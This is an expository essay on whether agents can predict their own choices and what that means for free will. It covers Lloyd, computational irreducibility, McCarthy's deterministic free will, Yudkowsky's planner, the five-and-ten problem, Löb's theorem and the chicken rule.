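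A phone's operating system does better on Lloyd's criteria for free will. It decides which apps run and when to interrupt them, allocates memory to them and to itself, and could simulate other computers. Lloyd imagines asking it whether it knows the outcomes of its decisions beforehand, and it replies that it has to run its algorithms to find out. He concludes that the operating system seems to meet all the criteria, though it need not be conscious.

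To count the phone as universal, Lloyd has to assume it can get more memory whenever it needs it. A phone with a fixed 20 gigabytes has a finite number of internal states, as the thermostat does, although the phone's number is about 48 billion digits long. If such a machine runs without new input or randomness and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever. In principle, then, a forecaster could always find out whether the machine will stop, so the halting problem doesn't make the machine's decisions uncomputable. For real devices, the relevant obstacle is the time forecasting takes.

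The last question of the test also needs a third answer, "some of them". Suppose the agent that adds a million numbers can model itself and knows the formula. It can answer yes to the first three questions and correctly predict that it will go left. By Lloyd's rule, it would be lying if it answered yes to the last question, but a plain no would also be misleading.

### Attempts to say when there is no shortcut

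Lloyd's argument would be stronger if we could show that a particular agent's decision procedure has no shortcut. The physicist and software developer Wolfram had already named this property computational irreducibility in *A New Kind of Science*. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is essentially to run the same computation. Wolfram's examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change color according to simple rules about their neighbors. Some of them produce patterns so complicated that they seem to follow no rule. He strongly suspects that our brains also carry out irreducible computations, and he believes this is the origin of our apparent free will.

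Computational irreducibility concerns individual processes, so it could close the gap in Lloyd's argument, but only if someone can define it exactly and show that an agent has it. Zwirn and Delahaye attempted a definition in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011). Roughly, if f(n) is the state of a process after n steps, the process is irreducible when every efficient program for calculating f(n) essentially has to calculate f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n−1) first. Adding up the whole numbers is not irreducible, because the formula n(n+1)/2 gives the millionth total without the 999,999 before it. Krumm and Müller point out in *Free Agency and Determinism* (2023) that it isn't clear how many functions meet this definition.

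They also think that how long a prediction takes is the wrong thing to measure. In their example, a machine scans the apartment of John, an emotional cook, and a computer locked in a safe then simulates him to find out what he will make for breakfast. He makes an omelette with maple syrup because he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian. If the computer can predict the omelette without representing his memories, John may have reason to worry that his thoughts weren't the source of his choice, whether the computer finishes before or after breakfast.

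Krumm and Müller therefore propose a property they call computational sourcehood. A process has this property if attempts to reproduce its outputs typically succeed only by copying the process almost exactly, step by step, however long that takes. They conjecture that many processes have it. Stating the conjecture precisely requires defining when one machine contains a copy of another, which is difficult.

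Krumm and Müller at first require that a simple function can read the state of the copied machine, step by step, from the state of the machine that copies it. By this definition, a machine that only counts its own steps contains a copy of every machine, because a function that meets a strict limit on running time can treat the count as an instruction to run some other machine for that many steps. The definition also excludes genuine copies, because a simulator could encrypt nearly all of its working so that no simple function could read it. Krumm and Müller suggest that similar states of the copied machine should correspond to similar states of the copier, but they leave both the exact definition and the conjecture open.

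If the conjecture is true and applies to John, he can't calculate exactly what he will choose for breakfast without going through something like the thoughts that lead to the choice. Lloyd's conclusion would then come much closer to applying to a single agent's decision. But a friend can guess "omelette" because John made one last Sunday, without reproducing John's thoughts, and John can make the same guess about himself.

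### What physical systems can know about themselves

Two other results apply to every individual observer or forecaster. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves limits that don't depend on the laws of physics. He represents anything that observes, predicts or remembers as an "inference device" with a setup, which includes the question it is considering, and a yes-or-no conclusion. Every inference device fails on some question about its own conclusion. For example, if it is asked "Will your answer to this question be no?", either answer is wrong.

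*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* explains that neither unlimited computing power nor answering after the event would overcome the limit, so it covers more than foresight. It applies to an agent's own choice only if the choice is set to contradict whatever the agent answers, as the box's flash contradicts the forecast. What the agent will eat for breakfast normally doesn't depend on its answer in this way. In Wolpert's framework, two devices that can be set up independently also can't both infer each other's conclusions.

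Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proves that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. According to *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008), the reason is obvious in classical physics, because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or independently variable features, than the whole system. For example, if an observer consists of 10 switches in a system of 12, the system has 4,096 possible states but the observer has only 1,024 with which to record them, so some states of the system must look the same to it. *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (2018) describes a similar result from 2005, that an observer can't perfectly observe some of its own properties.

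An agent may still be able to foresee its choice under Breuer's theorem. If the states that look the same to the agent all lead to the same decision, it can predict that decision without knowing which state it is in.

### Unpredictability as a sign of agency

Azadi (2025) treats unpredictability as part of being an agent. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* argues that for any truly autonomous system, some questions about its future behavior are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer all questions of that kind. Azadi defines an autonomous system as one that has internal states that don't depend only on its current input, uses them to generate actions, and both senses and changes its environment. Azadi then argues that such a system can do anything a universal Turing machine can do if it can achieve arbitrary goals.

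This conclusion depends largely on the condition about arbitrary goals, but a corollary drops that condition and extends the result to every autonomous system. A thermostat is a counterexample. Suppose it turns the heating on below 18 degrees, turns it off above 20, and leaves it unchanged in between. At 19 degrees, its action depends on its internal state as well as the temperature, and it both senses and changes the room. It seems to meet Azadi's definition, but it is easy to predict. Azadi also considers what an outside observer can work out about an agent's behavior, not whether the agent can foresee its next choice.

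In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) discusses whether an agent can know how far ahead it can predict its environment. In a chaotic system, errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, and the first measurement is a thousand times more precise than the forecast has to be, the forecast stays good enough for about ten days. Ganguly sketches a proof that an agent can't compute this limit for arbitrary chaotic environments, and calls the problem "uncomputable self-prediction". But an agent could know that it will take an umbrella today without knowing how many days ahead its weather forecasts are reliable.

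In *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, Clech (2026) defines free action in a way that requires an act to be the event that first singles out one of several possible futures. If a forecaster in contact with the agent already has the exact outcome available, the act only carries out what the forecast singled out, so it is not free. Clech also assumes that people could use any efficient program as a passive forecaster without changing whether the act is free. It follows that no efficient program can pick out free acts in advance. Together with a further assumption about short records that verify acts afterwards, this implies that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

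These results depend on their assumptions, and Clech doesn't claim to have shown that human decisions satisfy them. A companion paper, *Ontological free will as incompressible information adjunction* (Clech, 2026), considers acts that no program can compute beforehand, however long it runs, but it doesn't prove that people perform such acts either. Both papers define free action in a way that already excludes exact foreknowledge, so neither gives independent evidence that agents can't foresee their choices.

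Awkwardly, the definition also implies that if Lloyd's wife knew exactly what he would order for lunch at Josie's, and the two of them formed one connected system in Clech's sense, then his order wasn't free, even though he felt that anything was possible. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) rejects this kind of requirement. Someone's friends may be able to predict from her preferences that she will choose a non-alcoholic drink, but she still makes a genuine choice and could have chosen otherwise. On that view, Lloyd chose his chile rellenos freely, and would have done so even if he had known on the way to the restaurant what he would order.

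## A program that chooses by comparing imagined actions

Lloyd's theorems apply to all deciders, however they reach their answers. Many programs decide by listing the available actions, working out where each would lead and taking the best. A chess program works this way, and it can treat several moves as open even though it will only ever play one of them.

Suppose a chess program has three legal moves. It can move its king, push a pawn or take a knight. To score a move, it sets up the board as though it had made that move and works out the opponent's best reply. It also records the best move so far.

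| Move the program has just tried | Score, in pawns | Best move so far |
|---|---|---|
| Move the king | −2 | Move the king |
| Push the pawn | +1 | Push the pawn |
| Take the knight | −6 | Push the pawn |

The program pushes the pawn. It uses no random numbers, so the position and the code determined this move before the comparison began. But the answer was not stored in its memory at the start. To find it, the program had to set up a board on which it had taken the knight, even though it was never going to take it.

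After the program scores the second move, its memory already contains the pawn move, which it will eventually play. But its memory would be exactly the same if taking the knight were about to score +3, and then the program would take the knight. The stored move becomes a decision only when the program has nothing left to compare. If the second move gave checkmate, the program could skip the third, but it would be making its decision earlier, not predicting it.

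An outsider may be able to predict a program's choice before the program has made it. In *Free Will—Even for Robots*, McCarthy (2000) imagines Martians who calculate a chess program's move from the state of its electronics. Someone with less computing power could run the same program on a second computer. An ordinary chess player might rule out the disastrous moves but not be able to tell which of two others the program will choose.

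### McCarthy's simple deterministic free will

The chess player sees two moves as possible for the program, although the electronics allow only one. According to McCarthy, a program that chooses needs to see its own actions in a similar way. In his theory, which he calls "simple deterministic free will", a deterministic process makes the decision in two parts. The first part uses a non-deterministic theory, which lists the possible actions and the result of each without stating which will happen. The second part compares the results and carries out the preferred action.

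McCarthy's example is greedy John, who can do either A1 or A2. Result(a, s) stands for the situation that follows if John does action a in situation s. John has $2 million in Result(A1, S0) and $1 million in Result(A2, S0). These two statements don't imply that John will do either action. If we add that John prefers more money to less and does whichever action has the result he prefers, it follows that he does A1. McCarthy thinks this may be about as simple as free will can get. He disagrees with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that free will requires a complex system.

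On this account, a program's ignorance of its next move isn't enough for free will. A tic-tac-toe program could look up each position in a table instead of comparing moves. It would play exactly like a program that compares moves, and it wouldn't have its move until the lookup was done. But it would have no free will in McCarthy's sense, because it would never consider an alternative.

Because this difference may not show in behavior, McCarthy suggests an experiment with apes. An ape pushes a lever that sends a prize to the left or right. The prize bounces off six baffles and reaches either the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 64 arrangements. If an ape that has practiced on 32 of them succeeds on the other 32 without more trial and error, it is probably working out the consequences of each push.

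McCarthy's definition of what an agent *can* do doesn't mention ignorance either. It revises the one in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969). To find out what one part of a machine can bring about, we replace its outputs with signals we choose. The part can bring about anything that some sequence of these signals would achieve. In one example, part 1 sends signal 2 to part 2, which moves from state 0 to state 2 and can never go back down. If part 1 had sent signal 1, part 2 would have moved to state 1. So part 1 can put part 2 in state 1, but won't. McCarthy credits the phrase "I can, but I won't" to Sarah McCarthy, aged four.

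McCarthy argues that a robot should apply this definition to itself, and count everything its outputs could achieve as possible, because it "does not know (has not computed) in advance what it will do". But the definition would give the same answer if the robot *had* computed what it will do. The signals come from outside, so it makes no difference which signal the part would have sent or whether anyone knows it. An agent that used this method could know that it will do A1 and still work out correctly what A2 would lead to.

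McCarthy wanted to make robots more useful, and he thought the chess programs of his day lacked information about their own options. They scored each move but didn't consider the available moves as a whole. A human player notices when a position is cramped, meaning that few of the available moves avoid disaster, and tries to cramp the opponent. McCarthy guessed that a program would need this kind of knowledge to play as well as IBM's Deep Blue with a millionth of the computation. A robot that detected it had too few options could also arrange to have more next time, as a person might drive to work instead of cycling so that they can shop on the way home.

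For McCarthy, the designer's job is to add self-knowledge to the program. The program lacks its decision only because it hasn't finished choosing, so nobody has to hide the decision from it.

### "Could" as a label in a search

Yudkowsky's *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) explains the word "could" using a simple planning program. The program starts from its present state and collects every state it can find a way to reach, until the collection includes its goal. If it can get from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it labels Berkeley "reachable" without going anywhere. It has to label its own actions reachable from the start, or it would have nothing to search. Yudkowsky proposes that human brains run a planner like this, and that when the planner labels something reachable, we feel that we could do it.

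Yudkowsky thinks this also explains why determinism seems to threaten freedom. A planner needs another label for states it has ruled out, such as those that require a perpetual motion machine. When people hear that physics allows only one future, they take it to mean that all their actions except one are ruled out in this way, which contradicts their feeling that several are reachable. He replies that "reachable" only means that something would happen if the agent chose it. In this sense, a person could jump off a cliff even if their brain is such that they will never choose to.

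Ignorance plays a larger part in Yudkowsky's account of the feeling of freedom than in McCarthy's. *The Ultimate Source* attributes the feeling to not knowing which option you will choose, combined with having the options labeled as reachable. A jail cell can remove the feeling by taking away the options, and a decision can remove it by being so strongly forced that you were never uncertain about it. But Yudkowsky's cliff example shows that "I could" doesn't require uncertainty, because you can be sure that you won't jump and still be right that you could.

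Yudkowsky also writes that an algorithm of this kind can't know which output it will produce until it has finished running, but one of his own examples suggests that this is too strong. A planner has to cover at least one of three boards with dominoes, each of which covers two neighboring cells. If the cells are alternately gray and yellow, every domino covers one of each color, so a board can't be covered unless it has equal numbers of both. Only the third board does. The planner can use this shortcut to predict part of its decision, that it won't choose a plan for either of the first two boards, before it has found a plan for the third.

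*My summary of Eliezer's position on free will*, a student's summary of these posts, said that our brains need to "pretend" that we could choose different things. A commenter made a similar point to the one above, replying that no pretense is necessary because we really don't know what we will do. The commenter added that we can still anticipate a decision before making it, as long as the anticipation plays no direct part in selecting the decision.

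### Two accounts that give ignorance a smaller part

In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) describes an agent in a simulated world with fruit to its right and a cliff to its left. The agent works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and fall if it moved left, so it moves right. The simulation's program determined this from the start, but Drescher argues that the agent still chose, just as a computer still adds up a list of numbers even though the total is already determined. McCarthy thought Drescher's notion of a choice system matched his own pretty well.

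In Drescher's account, an agent chooses an action based on what would happen if it took that action. He applies this to Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take either a large box alone or both the large box and a small box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the large box only if it predicted that the person would take that box alone. Normally the large box is opaque, so the person can't see whether the money is there before choosing.

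In another version, both boxes are transparent. The predictor first simulates how the person would react to seeing the million, and puts the money in the box only if the simulated person leaves the $1,000 behind. The million therefore shows the person that the predictor expects them to leave the $1,000. The predictor reveals this prediction only if it is a fixed point, meaning that it would still come true after the person saw it.

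Someone who sees the million and trusts the predictor can infer that they will take only the large box. Drescher argues that they still have a choice, and that they should take only that box because the million wouldn't be there if they took both. He admits that this advice is deeply counterintuitive. If he is right, an agent can know which option it will take and still have a reason to compare it with the other. The argument depends on a theory of what would be the case if the agent acted differently, which Drescher doesn't provide in his talk but sketches in his book *Good and Real*.

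Blum and Blum (2022), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, explain the feeling of freedom with a mathematical model of consciousness called the Conscious Turing Machine. The machine has many specialized processors that compete to put short messages into a small short-term memory. At each tick of its clock, the machine broadcasts the winning message to all the processors, and these broadcasts are its conscious thoughts. In a chess game, it might first broadcast a question about which move to make, then possible moves and their consequences. The Blums define the feeling of free will as the sequence of thoughts the machine has while it works out which option best suits its goals.

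They agree with Lloyd that the machine doesn't consciously know its decision until it has made it, but they attribute the feeling to the machine's recognition that it has choices and must keep deliberating to select one, rather than to this unpredictability. According to their earlier paper, *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021), the machine's model of itself includes a label that marks it as choosing its next move. This is close to the self-knowledge that McCarthy wanted designers to add.

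The Blums' account still involves some ignorance, because a machine that already knew its best move would seldom need to keep deliberating. Their machine also doesn't know *how* it reaches a decision, because it never broadcasts most of its processing. This can make a decision seem to come from nowhere, but it is different from not knowing what the decision will be.

### What the search doesn't explain

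Explaining why people feel free does not settle whether they are free. In the discussion of the student's summary, one critic asked where the other options are if every step of a decision has probability 1. Others answered that the options are representations in the brain, and that choosing means selecting among them. On this view, someone who decides to flap their arms and fly has made a real choice, even though flying was never possible.

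This answer explains how a deterministic agent can choose. But an incompatibilist who thinks that freedom requires more than one possible future won't accept that representing several futures is enough. The chess program represented a board on which it had taken the knight, but the game could never have reached that position. A commenter on *The Ultimate Source* objected that nobody had ever doubted that people have the kind of control Yudkowsky describes, so calling it "free will" doesn't answer those who meant something else by the term.

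Yudkowsky replies that the feeling of choosing freely is no evidence that we are the ultimate source of our choices, so we shouldn't read that claim into the feeling and then call the feeling false. In *Thou Art Physics* (2008), he goes further and argues that control *requires* determinism, at least in parts of the world, because an agent's wishes can't bring anything about unless they are lawfully connected to its acts. This is a good reason to want reliable connections between deciding and acting, but it doesn't rule out chance in a decision, since a chess program that broke ties at random would still choose by comparing moves.

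A program can also search without feeling anything. McCarthy wrote that chess programs have free will in his sense but are not conscious of it. Yudkowsky's account explains why a being that has feelings would feel that several actions are open to it, but not whether a particular program has any feelings. The Blums' machine feels free by their definition, but someone who doubts that broadcasting messages amounts to consciousness will doubt that the machine feels anything.

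### Whether predicting yourself is the same as deciding

A perfect model of an agent that chooses by running a search would have to reproduce that search. *On decision-prediction fixed points*, a short essay on LessWrong, concludes that an agent that models its own thoughts well enough is in effect making the decision. Conversely, an agent with no weakness of will that has decided what to do next has also correctly predicted what it will do.

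The essay adds that some of these predictions are fixed points, meaning that believing them makes them true. People who think they are competent may work to improve and become competent, while people who think they are incompetent may not try. The essay recommends choosing the more useful of the two beliefs.

The first part of the argument is correct if the agent forecasts its choice by making the same comparison it would use to choose, but it can also forecast in other ways. Suppose the chess program has a record of its games showing that it has nearly always recaptured after losing its queen. At the start of a new game, it can forecast that it will recapture if it loses its queen again. It hasn't chosen that move, since the position doesn't exist yet and it hasn't compared any options. People can similarly forecast distant decisions from habit. They can also learn what they will do from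 someone else, as in the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi's cases of testimony.

Weakness of will shows even more clearly that predicting an action differs from deciding on it. One commenter described people as two agents sharing a skull. The first wants to get things done and writes blog posts, while the second likes lying in bed and at least partly controls what the body does. The first can correctly predict that they will stay in bed, but "that still doesn't stop it happening". The essay's author replied that weakness of will is a failure to predict yourself. That may be true of someone who sincerely expects to get up at six and doesn't. But someone who decides to get up, expects to stay in bed anyway, and does stay in bed has predicted their action correctly.

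The author also argued that an agent must be somewhat uncertain about its choice in order to consider alternatives. If it were certain of its action and assumed that it did something else, its assumptions would contradict each other, and any conclusion would follow from them. Another commenter answered that you can know exactly what a tic-tac-toe program will do and still ask what would happen if it made a different move, and that you can ask the same about yourself. Both may be right about different agents. The contradiction arises if the agent adds "I do something else" to everything it already believes, but an agent that follows McCarthy's method avoids this by replacing its output with another one and setting aside what it knows about how it chooses.

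### Behavior that is easier to produce than to predict

The opposite proposal treats free will as a failure of self-prediction. *The Ammann Hypothesis*, which credits the idea to Nora Ammann, begins with a fox chasing a hare. The fox needs the larger brain because it has to predict the path that the hare only has to produce. The essay then applies this to a brain that tries to predict its own actions. If its actions are harder to predict than to produce, the brain will see them as uncertain and may conclude that a mysterious force, which it calls free will, chooses them.

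The essay's example is a process with two hidden states, A and B. In a simple version, a machine in state A always outputs 0, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In state B, it either outputs 0 and stays in B or outputs 1 and returns to A, again with equal probability. An observer sees the digits but not the states.

After a 1, the observer knows that the machine is in state A, so the next digit must be 0. After that 0, the machine is equally likely to be in either state, and the chance that the next digit is 1 is 1/4. After two 0s in a row the chance is 1/3, after three it is 3/8, and after n it is n/(2n + 2). Because the chance is different for every length of run, a predictor that uses a separate state for each forecast needs infinitely many states, although the machine has only two. *Optimality and Complexity in Measured Quantum-State Stochastic Processes* (2022) defines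 a whole class of processes that a finite machine can generate but no finite predictor of this type can predict. Riechers (2023), in *Ultimate limit on learning non-Markovian behavior*, notes that every such process has a predictor with infinitely many states.

A commenter pointed out that a different kind of predictor needs hardly any memory, because it only has to count the 0s since the last 1 and put that number into a formula. In practice, the count would never take more than about 500 bits. The author replied that the claim was about predictors with separate states, and that a gap remains even if it isn't infinite.

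Even then, the gap can be small. In *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017) used a fox and a mouse to ask the same question, and calculated the memory each task needs for some simple processes. One is a coin that switches from its last result 45% of the time. A predictor has to store the last result, which takes one bit. A machine can generate the same sequence with an average of about 0.57 bits by usually tossing a fair coin and only occasionally repeating the last result.

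The two-state machine changes state at random, so even a perfect predictor, whatever its size, can't know whether the next digit will be 1. This randomness doesn't help explain why a deterministic agent would be uncertain about its choices.

There is also evidence that successful prediction makes people feel *more* in control of their actions. In *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action*, Lukitsch describes the influential comparator model, according to which we experience thoughts and actions as our own only when we predict them successfully. Researchers have since rejected its single explanation for both thinking and bodily movement. The theory doesn't directly contradict Ammann's proposal, because someone might be unable to predict which way they will turn and still predict accurately how the turn will feel once they begin. But it counts against the idea that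 an action feels chosen simply because we failed to predict it.

The fox's main disadvantage is that it can't see the hare's internal state. An observer who could see the two-state machine's hidden state wouldn't need an infinite predictor, since the next digit is always 0 in state A and equally likely to be 0 or 1 in state B. The discussion also gives the example of a list that contains the product of two large primes, then the primes. A reader who sees only the product may be unable to work out what comes next, but the list's author knows because they chose the primes before multiplying them. Whether an agent is more like the reader or the author depends on how much the part of it that predicts can see of the part that chooses.

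## A proof-searching agent that must not prove its own choice

Vladimir Slepnev's agent from the 2010 discussion can read both its own program and the program of the world it acts in, whereas a chess program doesn't examine the code that compares its moves. An agent like Slepnev's can go wrong by proving what it will do before it has chosen, and the usual fix is a rule that keeps it from finding such a proof. It is therefore the main example supporting the view that designers must keep an agent from predicting its own decisions.

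In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, the agent doesn't know in advance what kind of world it will face. It searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, of statements of the form "if agent() returns A, then world() returns U". It then returns the A from the proved statement with the highest U.

A commenter asked what proof search adds to a simpler method. The agent could replace every call to agent() in the world's program with a fixed number, run the program for each possible number and keep the number that gives the best result. McCarthy similarly replaced a machine part's outputs with signals of his choice. Slepnev admitted that proofs don't add much when the world calls only agent(). They help when it also calls agent2(), a program with different text that provably returns the same answer. Replacing the calls to agent() would leave agent2() unchanged, but the agent can use the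 fact that the two answers always match in a proof. Slepnev's main aim was to show that perfect self-knowledge "doesn't necessarily stop you from considering counterfactuals about yourself".

### Proofs, and what "if" means in them

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. Slepnev's agents can use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. A number can encode the text of a program, so arithmetic can also express statements about what a program returns.

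A proof system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" gives a system that is still consistent but not sound, because the new axiom is false.

In formal logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and takes the $5. Then "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" is true because the agent doesn't take the $10. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets a million dollars" is true for the same reason. These are spurious counterfactuals, which are true regardless of what the $10 bill is worth.

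One of Slepnev's commenters gave an example of the damage they can do. An agent would get 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. An adviser tells it that it would get 1 if it took action 1 and 5 if it took action 2, so it takes action 2. The adviser's first statement is now true because the agent didn't take action 1, and the second is true because the agent did get 5 for action 2. Slepnev remarked that such an adviser could be "100% truthful and evil at the same time".

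He argued that his own agent was safe. If it could prove that it wouldn't take the $10, it could also prove that taking the $10 would bring a million dollars, or any other sum. Since it acts on the highest sum it finds, it would then take the $10, and so it would have used arithmetic to prove something false. This argument works if the search runs long enough to reach the proof of the higher sum, but the agent can't learn from the world's program how long that is. An agent that searches without a limit has to stop at some proof, and it may find a spurious one first.

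### How the agent comes to take five dollars

The argument that such an agent can fail uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. We trust arithmetic, so for any statement P we accept that if P has a proof, P is true. Löb showed that arithmetic can prove this about P only if it can also prove P. The Nora who does whatever a forecast says will go to the party if someone tells her she will go, but nobody has to tell her. If she instead went whenever there was a proof that she would go, and arithmetic could show this about her, then such a proof would have to exist.

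*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) applies the theorem to the two bills. The paper's agent tries possible amounts for each bill in a fixed order and records the first one for which it finds a proof. It then takes the bill with the higher recorded amount. Suppose it tries $5 first for the $5 bill and $0 first for the $10 bill.

1. The world's program shows that if the agent takes the $5 bill, it gets $5. The agent finds this proof and records $5.
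2. Suppose there is a proof that the agent takes the $5 bill.
3. Then there is also a proof that it doesn't take the $10 bill.
4. So there is a proof of "if the agent takes the $10 bill, it gets $0", because the first half of that statement is provably false.
5. The agent tries $0 first for the $10 bill, so it finds this proof and records $0.
6. Since $5 is more than $0, the agent takes the $5 bill.

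Steps 2 to 6 show that if there is a proof that the agent takes the $5, then it takes the $5. These steps rely only on the two programs and ordinary logic, so this conclusion can also be proved in arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, there is then a proof that the agent takes the $5, as step 2 supposed. The agent therefore ends up with $5, which is known as the five-and-ten problem.

The same reasoning can't prove that the agent takes the $10. The agent records $10 for that bill only after failing to find a proof for $0, and arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that even one statement has no proof would prove that arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

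Everything the agent has proved is true, so it can't discover a mistake by checking its work or thinking for longer. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that takes the $10 by default and takes the $5 only if it finds a proof that the $5 pays more. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5.

That agent may seem rigged because it treats the two bills differently, so Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that tries short proofs first and acts on the first comparison it finds, whichever bill that favors. It takes the $10 because the honest proofs are very short, but this depends on the world being simple. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits the researcher Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes a world that runs a long calculation before paying out the $10. An honest proof must account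 for the calculation, but a spurious one can leave it out because the agent never takes the $10, so the spurious proof may be shorter. If the calculation ends in a payment of $0 instead of $10, taking the $5 is correct, but the agent may make that choice for a spurious reason.

People don't have this trouble. Someone who knows they will take the $10 may find it absurd to imagine taking the $5, but they still see that the $5 is worse and take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant think the problem shows that we don't understand how any agent, including a person, works out what would happen if it did something it won't do. They don't expect future machines to lose money in this way.

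### The chicken rule

Benson-Tilsen's derivation starts from a proof that the agent takes the $5. The researcher Vladimir Nesov found a way to make sure that no such proof exists. He worked out the explicit rule in April 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev published a version that December in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. UDT is updateless decision theory, an approach in which an agent considers what would follow if its program gave a certain answer, wherever in the world that program runs. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. Slepnev's agent uses it only to find out whether a statement has a proof in some system S, such as Peano arithmetic. It decides in three steps:

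1. If S proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, find for each action an amount U such that S proves "if I take this action, I get U". If some action has no such amount, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest amount.

The first step is the chicken rule, named after "playing chicken with the universe". It is a diagonal step, like the inverter in the red and green box. If S proved that the agent wouldn't take the $10, the agent would take it, and S would have proved something false. A sound system proves nothing false, so if S is sound, it never proves this and the rule never fires.

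The rule still has an effect because it changes what S can prove. In the derivation above, a proof that the agent took the $5 led it to take the $5. With the rule in place, such a proof would imply that the agent doesn't take the $10, so the agent would take the $10. Löb's theorem no longer applies, because proving that the agent takes the $5 would no longer make it true.

Slepnev demonstrated the agent on the usual version of Newcomb's problem, in which the large box is opaque. In his program, the world calls the agent twice, once to predict its choice and fill the boxes, and once to see which boxes it takes. Two lemmas then show that the agent takes only the large box:

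- S proves that taking only the large box brings $1 million and that taking both brings $1,000. This follows from the world's program without looking at how the agent works, because both calls return the same answer.
- S doesn't prove any other amount for either action. Suppose S also proved that taking only the large box brings $42. The agent can't get both $42 and $1 million from the same action, so S would prove that it doesn't take the large box alone. The chicken rule would make the agent do exactly that, so S would be unsound.

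The agent therefore compares only $1 million and $1,000. Without the second lemma, it might first find a proof that taking only the large box brings nothing, and then take both boxes, which would make the proof's conclusion true. A commenter pointed out that a program that always takes only the large box would do equally well here, but Slepnev's agent can solve many other problems with the same code. It also cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Slepnev had no good solution for opponents that weren't exact copies of the agent.

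Anyone who assumes that S is sound can use the two lemmas to predict that the agent will take one box. The agent can't reach this conclusion within S, because S can't prove its own soundness. The prediction is therefore hidden from the agent, as the forecaster's card was from the box, even though the agent has all the code it would need. Slepnev wrote that the oracle puts determinism "just out of the formal system's reach".

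### The rule without an oracle

No real computer has a halting oracle, and *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) gives a version for agents with limited computing time. Nesov thought an agent normally wouldn't be able to predict its own decision, but that it was unclear how to design one that provably wouldn't. If the agent's program always finishes, there is a proof of what it returns, and an agent that goes through every valid proof will eventually find it. The designer can only try to make sure the agent decides before finding that proof.

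In Newcomb's problem, we can write down the honest proofs that taking one box brings $1 million and that taking both brings $1,000. Let L be the length of the longer proof, and let N be the number of steps the agent needs to go through every proof of length L or less, in order of length. In Nesov's method, the agent first searches for N steps, which is long enough to find both honest proofs. If it finds a proof that it will take a particular action, it takes a different one. So if its proof system is sound, it can't prove during those steps which action it will take.

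This doesn't yet rule out every spurious counterfactual, because the agent might prove one without first proving what it will do. Suppose that within N steps it proved that taking one box would bring $0. Combined with the genuine proof that taking one box would bring $1 million, this proves that the agent won't take one box. The combined proof consists of two proofs of length at most L and a few lines joining them, so it is only slightly longer than 2L. Nesov therefore extends the protected search from N steps to a larger number, M, which is enough to cover proofs of that length. The agent would find the combined proof within M steps and then take one box, which can't happen if its proof system is sound. So it never finds the proof of $0.

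This protection takes a lot of computation. If the agent tries every possible string of symbols, the number of strings of length 2L is the square of the number of length L, so M is roughly the square of N or more. The designer also has to know L, unlike in the version with an oracle. A commenter called endoself noted that N is part of the agent's program, so increasing it might lengthen proofs about the agent and so increase L. Nesov agreed that this was possible. In Newcomb's problem the genuine proofs don't depend on how the agent works, so L stays the same, but a designer would need an upper limit on L that holds even after setting M.

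*Threatening to do the impossible*, a 2023 essay, arrived at the chicken rule independently, using Rosser's trick from logic. Its version similarly guarantees that any proof that the agent won't take an action must be longer than the proof of what that action would bring.

Nesov's view partly supports both of the first two answers to the main question. An agent with limited time will probably not find a proof of its own choice, even if nothing in its design prevents it. But a designer who wants to *prove* that the agent will choose well needs a guarantee that it won't find one, and the rule provides that guarantee.

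### Knowing what follows without knowing what happens

The chicken rule only keeps the agent from proving statements like "I will take one box". The agent can still prove "if I take one box, I get $1 million". Two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma need the second kind of statement to cooperate, because each wants to know that if it cooperates, the other will too. Nesov points out that making all their decisions unpredictable would hurt both of them.

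He suggests that making an event unpredictable on its own, but predictable given the agent's choice, "looks like a good candidate for what gaining control over that event means". This helps explain the part of apparent free will that ignorance alone doesn't. I can't work out how a tossed coin would land given each thing I might decide. An agent with the chicken rule can't rule out any of its actions, but it can work out what each would lead to. So from its point of view, several options are open and its choice determines what happens. Slepnev agreed that his first post could serve as a formal version of Yudkowsky's account of free will, though he preferred not to discuss free will there.

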